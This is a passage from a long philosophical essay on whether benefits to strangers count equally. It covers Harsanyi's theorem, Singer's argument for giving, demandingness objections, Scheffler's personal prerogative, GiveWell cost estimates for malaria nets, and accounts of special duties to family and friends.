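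The premises don't include the claim that benefits to different people add up, so the result is striking. But the weights need not be equal. All the premises still hold if Ann has a weight of 0.9 and Bob has a weight of 0.1. Lifting Bob from his worst possible life to his best is then only as good as lifting Ann a ninth of the way up her scale. Someone who valued nobles nine times as much as peasants could therefore accept the theorem.

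Equal weights require anonymity as a further premise. Suppose that 0 and 1 stand for the same levels of wellbeing in Ann's life as in Bob's. Anonymity then implies that Ann at 1 and Bob at 0 is as good as Ann at 0 and Bob at 1, so their weights are the same. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts that without such a premise Harsanyi has at most shown that some weighted sum is correct. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a version of the theorem for infinite populations. Harsanyi himself thought he needed no additional ethical postulate, according to a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*. But he derived equal weights by giving the observer an equal chance of being each person, which already assumes impartiality.

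### Sen and Weymark's objection

Even with anonymity, the theorem gives equal weight only to people's utilities, which it measures by how good various gambles are for them. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that utility measured this way might not match how well people's lives go. If utility is the square root of wellbeing, for example, the sum of utilities is the prioritarian square-root rule, which satisfies every premise, including anonymity, but violates the equal-weight axiom.

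To rule this out, Harsanyi needs what John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is better for a person than another if and only if it gives them more expected wellbeing. The hypothesis implies that an even chance of a life at 10 or a life at 0 is just as good for you as a life at 5 for certain, which many people would find reckless. Under the square-root rule, the gamble is only as good as a life at 2.5 for certain.

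The theorem still challenges prioritarians, because it links their attitude to inequality with an attitude to risk. Suppose Ann and Bob each have 5 for certain, and we can offer them a coin toss that will give 11 to one of them and 0 to the other. The toss raises each person's expected wellbeing from 5 to 5.5, so a prioritarian who accepts Bernoulli's hypothesis must agree that it is better for each of them. By the Pareto principle, it is then better overall. But the toss is certain to lead to (11, 0) or (0, 11), and the square-root rule ranks both below (5, 5). This prioritarian has to reject the Pareto principle for prospects, and some philosophers do, arguing that it should apply only to final outcomes.

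Others reject the use of expected utility theory for overall goodness. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that if only one of two people can have something, it may be better to toss a coin than to give it to one of them outright. Expected utility theory implies that if the two outcomes are equally good, a coin toss between them is no better than either. Anyone who thinks there was some reason to toss a coin for David's drug has a reason to side with Diamond, unless they count the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome.

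Greaves argues that Sen and Weymark's objection is largely about words. We all know what it means for one cube to be bigger than another, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. She thinks "wellbeing" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better, but nothing settled what it meant for one improvement to be twice as large as another. On her view, Harsanyi was entitled to settle this using gambles, and on that measure utilitarianism is true if his premises are.

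Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several other ways to measure well-being, such as counting the smallest increases in pleasure that a person can notice, or asking how many years in one state of health are as good as one year in another. If Greaves is right, Harsanyi's measure makes the axiom true, but a prioritarian could describe the same ranking of outcomes in different units and say that it gives priority to the worse off. The axiom would then be a weaker claim than it seemed.

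### Evolutionary debunking

Sidgwick found it equally evident that each person should pursue their own greatest good and that each person should pursue everyone's. He could not reconcile the two principles, and called this problem the dualism of practical reason. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) try to resolve it in favour of impartiality by asking where the competing beliefs came from.

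De Lazari-Radek and Singer start from Sharon Street's argument that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs by favouring those that helped our ancestors reproduce, not those that were true. Creatures who favoured themselves and their kin left more descendants, which would explain why favouritism seems right to us whether or not it is. Equal concern for strangers has no such advantage, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer attribute the belief in universal benevolence to a general capacity for reasoning, which evolved because it was useful for other things. They conclude that the evolutionary explanation undermines egoism and partiality but not universal benevolence.

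Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants these claims about evolution for the sake of argument and replies that they undermine too much. Universal benevolence requires us to weigh everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good for anyone, so by itself it gives us no reason to do anything. The most obvious addition is that suffering is bad. But few beliefs have a clearer evolutionary explanation, since animals that found injury unpleasant were more likely to survive and reproduce. If such an explanation discredits a belief, we lose our grounds for thinking that suffering is bad. We could reply that this belief survives careful reflection, or that we may rely on our deepest convictions, but parents can say the same about putting their children first.

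De Lazari-Radek and Singer had seen that evolution might undermine beliefs about wellbeing. They answered that if it undermined every theory of wellbeing, none would have an advantage, and we could return to our previous reasons for choosing between them. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great and then learn that they admire him only because they were brainwashed. They should stop believing that he is great rather than resume their argument.

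A more promising reply is that we know pain is bad because we can feel that it is. Kahane answers that we can learn by introspection that we are in pain and what the pain is like, but not that it is bad in the objective sense de Lazari-Radek and Singer need. He seems right, although many people will be more confident that agony is bad than of any premise in this debate.

Kahane also doubts that selection explains egoism. Believing that we have reason to promote *only* our own good would have served our ancestors badly in small, tightly knit communities. Selection more plausibly explains the belief that we should give some priority to ourselves and our kin. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, return to whether egoism is easier to debunk than benevolence. They concede that even if they are right about egoism, other fully impartial views may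 be as safe from debunking as theirs. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer the equal-weight axiom to an equally impartial prioritarian view.

### A ranking or a duty

Greaves divides textbook utilitarianism into an account of wellbeing, a method of adding it up, and the claim that we ought to do whatever has the best result. Harsanyi's arguments concern only the method of adding. If they succeed, and we also accept anonymity and Bernoulli's hypothesis, they establish the equal-weight axiom as part of a ranking of outcomes, but they do not show that anyone has to act on it. Harsanyi distinguished people's personal preferences from the moral preferences they have when they make themselves think impartially, and he knew that the two often conflict.

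Sidgwick and Hare both tried to establish a duty. If the strong form of Sidgwick's principle is self-evident, we must always do the most good we can. The weaker form is easier to believe, but it gives us only a duty that other duties can outweigh. If every step of Hare's argument succeeds, anyone who makes moral judgements must prescribe whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences, counted equally. Hare admitted that someone who made no moral judgements could escape this conclusion without contradicting themselves.

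The evolutionary argument could at most remove rivals to impartiality. To establish a duty, de Lazari-Radek and Singer still need Sidgwick's other premise, that a rational being must aim at good generally. A person could give up every belief that natural selection explains and still not accept that premise.

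## From equal value to a duty to help strangers

Combined with Sidgwick's premise that a rational being must aim at good generally, the equal-weight axiom would imply a duty to help strangers. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the premise is ambiguous. It might mean that a person who ignores the general good is irrational, or only that morality requires benevolence, which leaves open how much weight a rational person gives to morality.

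Nagel accepts Sidgwick's claim about value but doubts the claim about rationality. He asks whether each person's own perspective has "independent reason-giving force". If it does, I can agree that my money would do more good elsewhere and still have a good reason to keep it.

Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason left him with the same difficulty. Self-interest and benevolence would never conflict if a just God fully rewarded benevolence, but Sidgwick did not think ethics could prove that God does so. He could tell a rich man that morality required a large donation, but not that refusing would be irrational.

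### Singer's argument

The best-known argument for a duty to help distant strangers mostly avoids this theory. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote about a refugee crisis in East Bengal. Keeping nine million refugees alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. His argument has three premises, though he doesn't number them:

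1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money away, without making such a sacrifice.

It follows that they ought to give the money and that it is wrong not to. People usually call such gifts charity, which they consider good to give but not wrong to withhold. Singer accepts that people may think this way because a society cannot survive without rules against killing and stealing but can survive without helping outsiders. He denies that this justifies treating the help as optional.

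Singer's second premise links value to duty. It is weaker than it may look, because a "comparable" sacrifice includes doing something wrong in itself, so someone who thinks theft is always wrong need not steal for famine relief. It also covers only preventing bad things, and Singer leaves open whether making happy people happier is good but optional. The premise therefore requires less than Sidgwick's benevolence, and a prioritarian who rejects the equal-weight axiom could accept it.

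Singer also gives a moderate version, on which we ought to prevent something *very* bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He illustrates it with a child drowning in a shallow pond. You ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though your clothes will get muddy.

The strong version of Singer's principle requires you to keep giving until another pound would cause as much suffering to you and your dependents as it would relieve, which would leave you almost as poor as a refugee. The moderate version lets you stop when giving more would mean sacrificing something significant, but you still shouldn't buy new clothes just to look well dressed. Singer believes the strong version, but he offers the moderate one to show that even a principle he considers undeniable would greatly change how we live.

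The pond case is much better evidence for the moderate version. Helping the child requires almost no sacrifice, so we can infer little from our judgement about the case about what we owe when helping requires a large one. A narrower principle, such as a duty to help in emergencies we come across in person, could also explain that judgement.

The moderate version has a problem too, as the philosopher John Arthur pointed out. It doesn't specify what is morally significant. In a postscript, Singer concedes that someone could attach moral significance to being fashionably dressed "without being obviously irrational", and that the moderate principle is therefore too weak. He still defends the strong version. Arthur thought we may give our own interests greater weight because they are ours, and Singer replies that moral judgements must be impartial or universalizable. This reply has the same weakness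 as Hare's argument, because "Everyone may give extra weight to their own interests" is also a universal rule.

### Distance

Singer holds that it makes no moral difference whether the person he can help is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali ten thousand miles away. He argues that any principle of impartiality rules out discriminating against people merely because they are far away. We may know better what a nearby person needs, but relief organisations have removed most of that advantage. In *Outsiders*, Singer adds that distance can affect how certain we are that our help will reach the right person. He thinks his critics have mainly objected to treating strangers like neighbours, which concerns relationships rather than distance.

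Frances Kamm objects that distance itself can affect how strong a duty to help is. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), she compares two cases in which you are visiting a foreign country where many children are drowning. In both cases, you have no tie to any of the children, and only you can save one of them, by putting $500 into a machine that is certain to scoop the child out. The pond is next to you in one case and in a distant part of the country in the other. Kamm thinks you have a stronger duty to the nearby child. She does not conclude that we owe little to people far away, since the weaker duty can still be strong.

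Peter Unger sides with Singer in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). Most people think a driver should take a badly injured stranger to hospital even if the blood will ruin the car's expensive leather seats. But they see little wrong with throwing away a letter from a charity that could save children's lives with $100. Unger argues that distance can't explain this difference, because we judge the driver much the same if the stranger calls for help by radio from miles away. He thinks we are lenient about the letter because of features that don't matter morally, such as how conspicuous the need is.

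Kamm's pair of cases is the better controlled test because only the distance changes, but it can't persuade anyone who judges the two cases alike. If nearness gives us a reason to help, that reason is agent-relative, because the same child is near one person and far from another. Kamm's view is therefore compatible with the equal-weight axiom. Even on this view, a rich person who gives nothing has little excuse unless distance weakens the duty enormously.

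### Other rescuers, uncertainty and repetition

Donating differs from rescuing the child in the pond in other ways that are easy to mistake for distance. For example, millions of other people could also donate. Singer thinks it absurd that you would be less obliged to save the child if you saw other people near the pond doing nothing. He takes another argument more seriously, which is that if everyone in my position gave £5, the refugees would have enough, and since I have no reason to give more than the others, I need not give more than £5. Singer replies that this conclusion holds only if the others do give £5, and they won't.

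One objection to Singer's advice is that if everyone followed it, relief funds would receive more than they could use and some sacrifices would be pointless. Singer answers that this could happen only if people all gave at about the same time without expecting others to. Otherwise, later donors can see how much the refugees still need.

Another difference is certainty. You can see the child in the pond, while a donor usually slightly reduces the risks that many people face. On the standard theory of choice under risk, a gift with a one in ten chance of saving a life is worth a tenth as much as a certain rescue. So a lower chance of success proportionally weakens the case for giving, but doesn't remove it.

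Repetition is probably the most important difference. Few people ever walk past a drowning child, but a donor who has saved one life can go on to save another. Each gift is small compared with a life, so the strong principle, applied to one gift at a time, requires a very large total. Garrett Cullity, in *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), contrasts this iterative reasoning with an aggregative approach, in which we consider everything the donor has already sacrificed. The pond case can't show which approach is right, because it involves only one rescue. A better test would be someone who passes a drowning child every day. Many people who are sure about the single child would be less sure that this person must save a child every day.

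### How much good a donation does

Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount. If wellbeing is *k* ln *y* for someone with income *y*, one more dollar adds about *k*/*y*. That is *k*/700 for a person on $700 a year and *k*/70,000 for a person on $70,000. If the incomes are already adjusted for price differences, a dollar adds about 100 times as much to the poorer person's wellbeing.

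The ratio is smaller for larger gifts. If the richer person gives the poorer one $700, the recipient gains ln 2, or 0.69, and the giver loses about 0.01, so the gain is 69 times the loss. The ratio also depends heavily on the assumption that the value of income is logarithmic. If the value of another dollar were inversely proportional to the square root of income, the dollar would be worth only 10 times as much to the poorer person. If it were inversely proportional to the square of income, the dollar would be worth 10,000 times as much. None of these figures includes the extra weight a prioritarian would give to benefits for the worse off.

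Health programmes can do more good than cash. In August 2026, the charity evaluator GiveWell described its largest grant so far, which will buy about 92 million insecticide-treated nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, the grant will avert about 67,000 deaths, or roughly $4,100 per death averted. GiveWell thinks 46 million of the nets would not otherwise have reached anyone, so it expects about one fewer death for every 690 additional nets, though donors will never know which children would have died.

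The estimate is uncertain. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that, in survey data from rural, high-malaria areas of the country, mortality was 1.3 percentage points lower among young children born in the year after a net campaign. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so this comparison alone doesn't rule out that the nets had no effect. A systematic review of studies in several countries provides better evidence. GiveWell estimates from it that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the location. The number of malaria deaths in the DRC is also uncertain, because it comes from a model based on little direct data.

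The $4,100 also leaves out most of the cost of distributing the nets. The grant covers $60 million of that cost, or about 30%, and other funders will pay most of the rest. Adding the other $140 million would bring the cost per death averted to about $6,200, though some of that money would probably have gone to nets anyway.

These figures are close to earlier ones. For programmes GiveWell funded from 2022 to 2024, its *Our Top Charities* gives average costs per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for vaccination incentives and $5,500 for nets. Costs vary widely by location, and GiveWell's estimates for vitamin A range from $1,000 to $8,500. Lives may also become more expensive to save as funders take up the best opportunities. On November 30, 2026, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving promised another $3.5 billion for GiveWell's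 recommendations. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) acknowledges that more funding makes further grants less cost-effective, but still expects GiveWell to find far more good opportunities than it can fund.

### Whether this asks too much

At these prices, someone on $70,000 a year could save about one child a year by giving away a tenth of their income. The strong principle would require them to do more. Singer accepts that, as things are, we ought to work full time to relieve great suffering, short of wearing ourselves out. If we are reluctant to believe this, he thinks our ordinary standards are at fault, not his argument.

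Many philosophers regard this conclusion as a reason to reject the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes James Griffin, who argues that nobody can flourish without commitments to particular people, causes and careers, and that we can't take up and drop these commitments at will. Bernard Williams thought that people lose their integrity if they have to treat their own projects as no more significant than anyone else's. Griffin also argues that morality cannot require what lies beyond the motivation of a normal human being. This limit would count against a demanding duty to give only if people were unable to give much more, and Singer replies that what people can do depends greatly on what those around them do and expect. For example, giving away half of one's income will seem absurd where people admire a rich man for giving away 5 percent of his.

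David Sobel made a more basic point in 2007. A morality that lets me keep my money also burdens the child who dies. If we call Singer's principle the more demanding one, we already assume that the burdens morality imposes on the helper matter more than the burdens it allows other people to suffer. That assumption may be right, but it needs a defence.

One way to avoid the problem is to accept that morality demands this much but deny that we always have most reason to do what it demands. David Brink has suggested that apparent moral worries about consequentialism may really be worries about morality itself. Sidgwick's rich man could take this view and keep his money without claiming to be doing right. But it seems odd to defend a moral principle by adding that people are often free to ignore it, and most consequentialists have not understood their theory this way.

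### Fair shares

Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), tries to limit the duty itself. He argues that nobody should have to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. Suppose ten equally rich people could meet a need of £100 by giving £10 each, but five of them refuse. Under the strong principle, the other five must give £20 each if they can do so without a comparable sacrifice. On Murphy's view, they have done enough once they have each given £10, even though this leaves the fund £50 short.

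This supplies what was missing from the argument about giving £5. Murphy knows that other people won't contribute, but thinks it unfair for those who do their duty to have to do other people's shares as well. But the people in need then go without. Imagine that two children are drowning, and you and another adult could each save one, but the other adult walks away. After you rescue one child, you have done your share, and Murphy's principle doesn't require you to rescue the second. Murphy replies that someone who could leave the second child to drown would have an appalling character. This reply seems too weak. The other adult has treated you unfairly, but the second child had no part in that, and has as strong a claim on you as the first did.

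### The personal prerogative

Samuel Scheffler limits the duty in another way. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), he defends a personal prerogative, a moral permission to give your own concerns more weight than they have from an impartial standpoint. Suppose the prerogative lets you multiply your own losses by M. If helping would cause you a loss of *c* and benefit others by *b*, you may refuse whenever M × *c* is at least as large as *b*. Helping still produces the better outcome and you are free to choose it, so Scheffler can accept the equal-weight axiom. His reason, which resembles Nagel's doubt about Sidgwick, is that people care about their own projects out of all proportion to the importance of those projects in the world as a whole, and that a reasonable morality should take account of this.

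Suppose you have $70,000 a year, you can give cash to any number of people who live on $700 a year, and wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. If *y* is your remaining income, your next dollar is worth *y*/700 times as much to one of them as it is to you. You may therefore stop giving when *y* has fallen to 700 × M.

| M | Income at which you may stop | Amount you must give |
|---|---|---|
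| 1 | $700 | $69,300 |
| 10 | $7,000 | $63,000 |
| 50 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| 100 | $70,000 | Nothing |

M has to be much larger to have the same effect when you can save lives. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) equates saving a year of healthy life for $100 with creating $1,000 of value per dollar spent for people who earn $50,000. That makes a healthy year worth $100,000 to people at that income. If a child who survives malaria gains sixty such years, the benefit is worth $6 million. Losing $4,100 when you earn $70,000 is about as bad as losing $2,900 when you earn $50,000, so the child's gain is about 2,000 times your loss.

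With M at 1,000, you would have to keep giving until you were down to about $34,000 a year. To keep the whole $70,000, you would need an M of about 2,000. That would also permit you to refuse to give up one day of healthy life to give a stranger five more years. These figures depend on a debatable exchange rate between money and life, and assume that the cost of saving a life stays the same. But they suggest that a prerogative large enough to justify how most rich people live would also excuse much callousness.

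Shelly Kagan raised a different objection in 1984. If I may give my own good 100 times as much weight as yours, I may refuse to lose one unit of wellbeing to give you 50. But by the same weighting, I may also take 50 units from you to gain one for myself. If the prerogative permits me to let a stranger die because saving them would cost me $10,000, it also seems to permit me to kill a stranger to get $10,000, which hardly anyone believes is permissible.

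The obvious reply is that the prerogative permits us to withhold help but not to do harm. Scheffler later considered a version with this limit. People who already believe in agent-relative prohibitions on killing and stealing can easily accept it, and it fits the purpose of the prerogative, since I can have a life of my own without being free to kill you. But the limit requires a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. Scheffler's book had argued that a prerogative has a good rationale and that prohibitions on harming people even to prevent greater harm do not. To defend the limit, he would have to explain why doing harm is worse than allowing it, which is much of what he had doubted anyone could explain.

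The prerogative also permits partiality without requiring it. If my child's welfare is one of my own concerns, I may give it M times the weight of a stranger's. But I may also give it no extra weight, and so neglect my child whenever strangers would gain more. Most people think it is wrong for parents to do this. If they are right, what I owe my child must come from something other than the prerogative.

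## Reasons to favour family and friends

If it is wrong for parents to neglect their child whenever strangers would gain more, the child has a claim on them that strangers lack. In *The Ethics of Partiality*, Lange calls this required partiality, to distinguish it from the partiality that a personal prerogative merely permits. Many philosophers think that at least some required partiality is basic, meaning that it doesn't have to be justified by an impartial rule or a good result. Much of the modern debate starts from two arguments by Bernard Williams.

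### Integrity and "one thought too many"

Williams's argument from integrity concerns what he called ground projects, the commitments that make someone the person they are. Suppose a woman has spent twenty years building up a village theatre, and could do slightly more good by taking a better-paid job and giving away her salary. On a strictly impartial theory, her attachment to the theatre is only one interest among millions, so she must take the other job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams thought that someone who gave up her ground projects would have no reason left to be moral, or to do anything at all. A morality that demanded this sacrifice would therefore undermine people's reasons for following it.

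This is plausible for a few of the deepest commitments, but most people survive the loss of a job or a cause they loved. The argument also applies to devotion to the theatre as much as to a marriage or a child. At most it shows that we may favour our families, not that we must.

Williams's better-known argument is about a man who sees his wife and a stranger drowning and can save only one of them. In Um's retelling in *Solving the Puzzle of Partiality*, the man has "one thought too many" if he considers general utility or moral principles before deciding. It should be enough for him that she is his wife. Michael Stocker made a similar point in 1976 about a friend who visits you in hospital. You would hope she came because you are her friend, not out of duty or to promote general happiness.

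These cases are good evidence about motives but weaker evidence about justification. A husband who has to consult a theory before saving his wife seems to lack something that a good marriage involves. But a good driver brakes for a child without thinking about why drivers ought to, and there is still a reason why they ought to. An impartialist can therefore agree with Williams about the husband's thoughts and still say that the rescue is right because things go best when spouses are disposed to act this way.

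The cases are also awkward for partialists. If Stocker's friend should not be thinking of her duty, then a husband who thinks "I have a special obligation to my wife" also has one thought too many. Anyone who insists that the right motive must match the justification must reject that obligation along with utilitarianism.

Partialists can make the more modest claim that our motives are some evidence of our reasons. Lange quotes Simon Keller, who thinks it would be depressing if people who act well towards those they love were systematically wrong about why they should. Reductionists, who derive duties to family and friends from more general duties, deny that our motives for acting must be what justifies our actions. Lange thinks the debate is at an impasse.

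Jeske (2020), in *Consequentialism and Partiality*, argues that the issue is how a theory justifies partiality, not how much partiality it can justify. A consequentialist might approve of nearly everything that good friends do for each other and still be wrong about why they should do it. Anyone who makes this criticism needs a better explanation of why friends should do these things.

### Projects, relationships and individuals

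The reasons that need explaining are agent-relative. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, anyone has a reason to buy Mary a dinner she would enjoy, but her friend Peter seems to have a further reason of his own. Keller's book *Partiality* (2013) compares three accounts of where such reasons come from.

Williams and Sarah Stroud have defended the projects account, on which I have a reason to favour my daughter because caring for her is one of the commitments that make me who I am. You don't share this reason because caring for her isn't one of yours.

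The account gives the wrong result for parents who don't care about their children. A father who has never taken any interest in his child has no such project, so he would have no special reason to look after the child. Even a devoted father could free himself from the duty by losing interest, though he may not give up his son the way a keen drummer may give up the drums. Keller also finds the account too self-centred, because someone worried about a friend is thinking about the friend and not about their own commitments.

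As Lange reports, Stroud replies that many relationships are joint projects, which can create duties. For example, if two people are writing a book together, neither may simply abandon it. This helps explain duties in marriages and friendships, but a newborn baby has not joined a project, and the indifferent father never began one. Susan Wolf has defended a more limited version, in which projects explain only why we *may* favour some people, and duties come from other sources, such as having made someone vulnerable to us. This version is easier to believe, but it no longer uses projects to explain what parents owe their children.

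On the relationships account, the reason to favour family and friends comes from the relationship itself. Niko Kolodny holds that personal relationships have final value, meaning they are valuable for their own sake. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly consists in seeing it as a source of special duties. He concludes that, since we have good reason to value some of our relationships in this way, we have good reason to see ourselves as having those duties, even if we never chose the relationship.

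The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Scheffler's view with an example. Suppose my neighbours start a monthly reading group and declare that everyone on the west side of town is a member. The group is good, and both they and I would benefit if I went, so I seem to have reason to value belonging to it. But I do nothing wrong by staying at home. Scheffler could answer that being declared a member is not a relationship, but he would then need to explain what counts as one.

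Diane Jeske holds that intimacy generates reasons directly, not through its value, according to a review of her earlier book *Rationality and Moral Theory* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She thinks we know these reasons by intuition and cannot derive them from anything more basic. Her view could give the indifferent father a duty, if being a parent is enough without actual intimacy. The duty is harder to explain if it depends on the value of the relationship, since a relationship between a child and a father who have never met has little value.

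Keller thinks the relationships account has the wrong focus too. If my reason to save a drowning friend is our friendship, I seem to be trying to keep the friendship going. Kolodny replies that people who value a relationship can still be focused on the other person. This is a good reply. People often say they have to go to the airport because "she is my mother", and nobody thinks they are worried about the state of the relationship. Jeske (2024), in *The Scope and Limits of Partiality*, also argues that defenders of the projects and individuals accounts have no compelling case against the relationships account.

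Keller's own view, the individuals account, is that my reason to help my friend is just that it would be good for him. The friendship is an "enabler", a term Keller takes from Jonathan Dancy. If you promise me a lift to the airport, the promise is your reason to drive me. The fact that nobody forced you to promise is not a further reason, but if someone had forced you, the promise would give you no reason to drive me. Keller thinks that a friendship similarly enables facts about my friend to give me reasons that other people lack. Likewise, a parent's reason to feed a hungry child is the child's need, and parenthood makes that need a special reason for the parent.

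Keller supports this with his own drowning case, set on a two-level pier. You are on the lower level with a life preserver, and I am on the upper level, where I can see more. I tell you that someone is drowning, then that it is someone you care about, then that it is a good friend of yours, and finally that it is Donald. He thinks you fully grasp your reason to help only when you hear the name. It makes no difference if I add that Donald is inhaling water through his nose and not his mouth.

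Um objects that there is only one person in the water, so you have a reason to throw the life preserver as soon as you know that someone is drowning. To test partiality, we would have to add a stranger who is also drowning and ask why you should throw it to Donald. Um makes a similar point about enablers. If you fix a friend's car and someone asks why you helped her and not another driver who is just as valuable, you have to say that she is your friend. By contrast, someone explaining why they are driving you to the airport would not normally mention that their promise was voluntary. The friendship therefore seems to be a reason in its own right.

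Keller answers that two people can have exactly the same value even though that value requires different things of people with different relationships to them. This is consistent, but it restates what we wanted to explain. Errol Lord raised another difficulty. If a relationship is what enables someone's need to give me a reason to help, a stranger's need seems to give me no reason at all. Lord and others instead treat relationships as intensifiers. On their view, everyone's need gives me a reason to help, and a relationship makes that reason stronger. This preserves the stranger's claim but doesn't explain why friendship or parenthood should strengthen the reason.

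### Why friendship counts and shared race does not

Racists sometimes say that favouring their own race is no different from looking after their own family, and anyone who believes in basic partiality needs a reply.

On the projects account, deep commitment to a project is enough to give someone a reason for partiality. White supremacists who build their lives around race would then have as good a reason to favour white people as parents have to favour their children. A defender can reply that only morally acceptable projects count, but whether a project is acceptable doesn't depend on how much it matters to the person who has it, so this restriction has to come from outside the account.

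The relationships account is better able to distinguish favouring friends from favouring one's own race, because sharing a race is a similarity, and two people of the same race may never have met. Philosophers usually describe friendship in terms of mutual caring, intimacy and shared activity, none of which shared race involves. Jeske, in *Are Obligations of Friendship Role Obligations?*, emphasises that friends construct their friendship themselves, apart from society's expectations. Two people do not construct a racial category between them in this way. Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, holds the narrower view that only loving relationships can ground special duties.

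These replies fit friendship well but are hard to extend to parenthood. A father who leaves before the birth has no intimacy or shared activity with his child. If we say that the biological tie alone gives him obligations to the child, we are relying on a bare fact about ancestry, as racists do.

A better reply is that parents cause their children to exist, which people don't do for the other members of their race. David Archard argues that those who cause a child to exist must ensure that someone cares for it adequately, which they can do by finding adoptive parents. Archard still has to say which causes count, because a landlord who rents a flat to a couple may also have helped to bring about their child. If his account works, it derives the father's duty from a general principle about responsibility for what we cause. The best candidate for basic partiality is then the bond that develops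 later between parents and the children they raise.

The individuals account has no separate reply, because neither race nor friendship affects a person's value. Keller and Lord need to explain why friendship enables or strengthens reasons to favour someone when shared race does not, and they would probably have to point to the same features of friendship as Jeske does.

A white supremacist club is a harder case than shared race, because its members do know and look after each other. Ronald Dworkin proposed that members of a group have special duties to one another if they see those duties as distinct from what they owe outsiders, owed by each member to every other, and based on equal concern for all members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a supremacist organisation could meet all these conditions. David Miller's stricter test requires that the relationship be valuable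 in itself and that the attachment not inherently involve injustice. That rules out the club, but two of its members might still have a real friendship that does not depend on their politics.

Even a good friendship can seem to call for wrongdoing. Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett imagine that Carl has killed someone and asks his friend Dave to help him hide the body. If they weren't friends, Dave should clearly go to the police. As Carl's friend, he seems to have a reason to protect him and a much stronger reason to report him. If friendship gave Dave no reason to help with a crime, turning in a friend would be no harder to justify than turning in a stranger, which would be odd.

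Lange and Brandt (2025) suggest that enemies may be justified in giving less consideration to each other's interests. Enmity, like friendship, is a relationship, and people can devote years of their lives to it. Lange and Brandt argue that the projects and relationships accounts can both be extended to enmity, and that doing so reveals problems with each. Many people would accept that you need not do favours for someone who bullies you. But if a feud can make a person's interests count for less, then we can owe some people less than we owe strangers.

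### Strength

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cait owe each other the same general duties, and then Ann and Ben become friends. They now spend time on each other that they might have given Cait. If Ann can help only Ben or Cait, she will help Ben, and her duties to him may sometimes override what she would have owed Cait. Cait is worse off, while Ann and Ben gain these advantages on top of the pleasure of their friendship. Scheffler calls this the distributive objection to special duties. A common reply is that Ann owes Ben more but owes Cait no less than before. But Cait still gets less help when Ann doesn't have enough time or money for both.

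The seriousness of the objection depends on how strong the special duties are. Drawing on Scheffler, Lange describes several ways in which they are stronger than general duties. You might have to risk your life to save your child from drowning, but not to save a stranger. You might have to help your sister before a stranger whose need is more urgent. And it may sometimes be permissible to harm someone to give your child a badly needed benefit, when it would be wrong to do so for a stranger.

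We can model the extra strength of reasons to help family and friends in two ways. Suppose a parent can help either their child, who would gain *c*, or a stranger, who would gain *s*. If the relationship multiplies the weight of the child's gain by *m*, the parent has more reason to help the child whenever *m* × *c* is greater than *s*. If the relationship adds a separate duty with weight *d*, the parent has more reason to help the child whenever *c* + *d* is greater than *s*, as long as the duty covers that kind of help.

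Suppose a parent can pay for either their child's school trip, worth 2 units of wellbeing, or a stranger's operation, worth 30. Let *m* be 20 and *d* be 40.

| Choice | Multiplier of 20 | Separate duty of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Trip (2) or operation (30) | Child, 40 to 30 | Child, 42 to 30 |
| The same, if the duty does not cover trips | Child, 40 to 30 | Stranger, 30 to 2 |
| Both gains ten times as large (20 or 300) | Child, 400 to 300 | Stranger, 300 to 60 |

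With a multiplier, only the ratio of the two gains matters, whereas a fixed extra weight makes the relationship matter less as the stakes rise. If a life is worth 1,000 units, this parent ought to save two strangers (2,000 units) rather than their own child (1,000 plus the extra 40), which few parents would accept. A fixed weight also makes small benefits too important. If it applied to every treat, buying the child an ice cream would take priority over giving a stranger 40 units of wellbeing. The separate duty is plausible only if it covers specific things, such as food, schooling and protection, and its weight depends on how much is at stake.

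Multipliers have problems too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that friends owe each other loyalty, but that we don't seem to have a weaker reason to be loyal to everybody, so friendship has nothing to multiply. The multiplier would also have to be about 2,000 to justify what well-off parents spend on their children, if money does about as much for a donor's child as for the donor. That is the same as the prerogative that let someone on $70,000 a year give nothing. With that multiplier, the donor ought to save their own child rather than 1,999 others.

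The two models can be combined. Parents might have a separate, strong duty to give their children a decent upbringing, along with a moderate multiplier for everything else. If the trip is an extra and the multiplier is 5, the stranger should get the operation, because it counts for 30 and the trip counts for 10. Many things parents now buy for their children would fail this test. Jeske reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. She thinks our reasons to care for our intimates are fundamental, but do not by themselves justify our practices, because we also have fundamental reasons to care for people in need.

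### Scope

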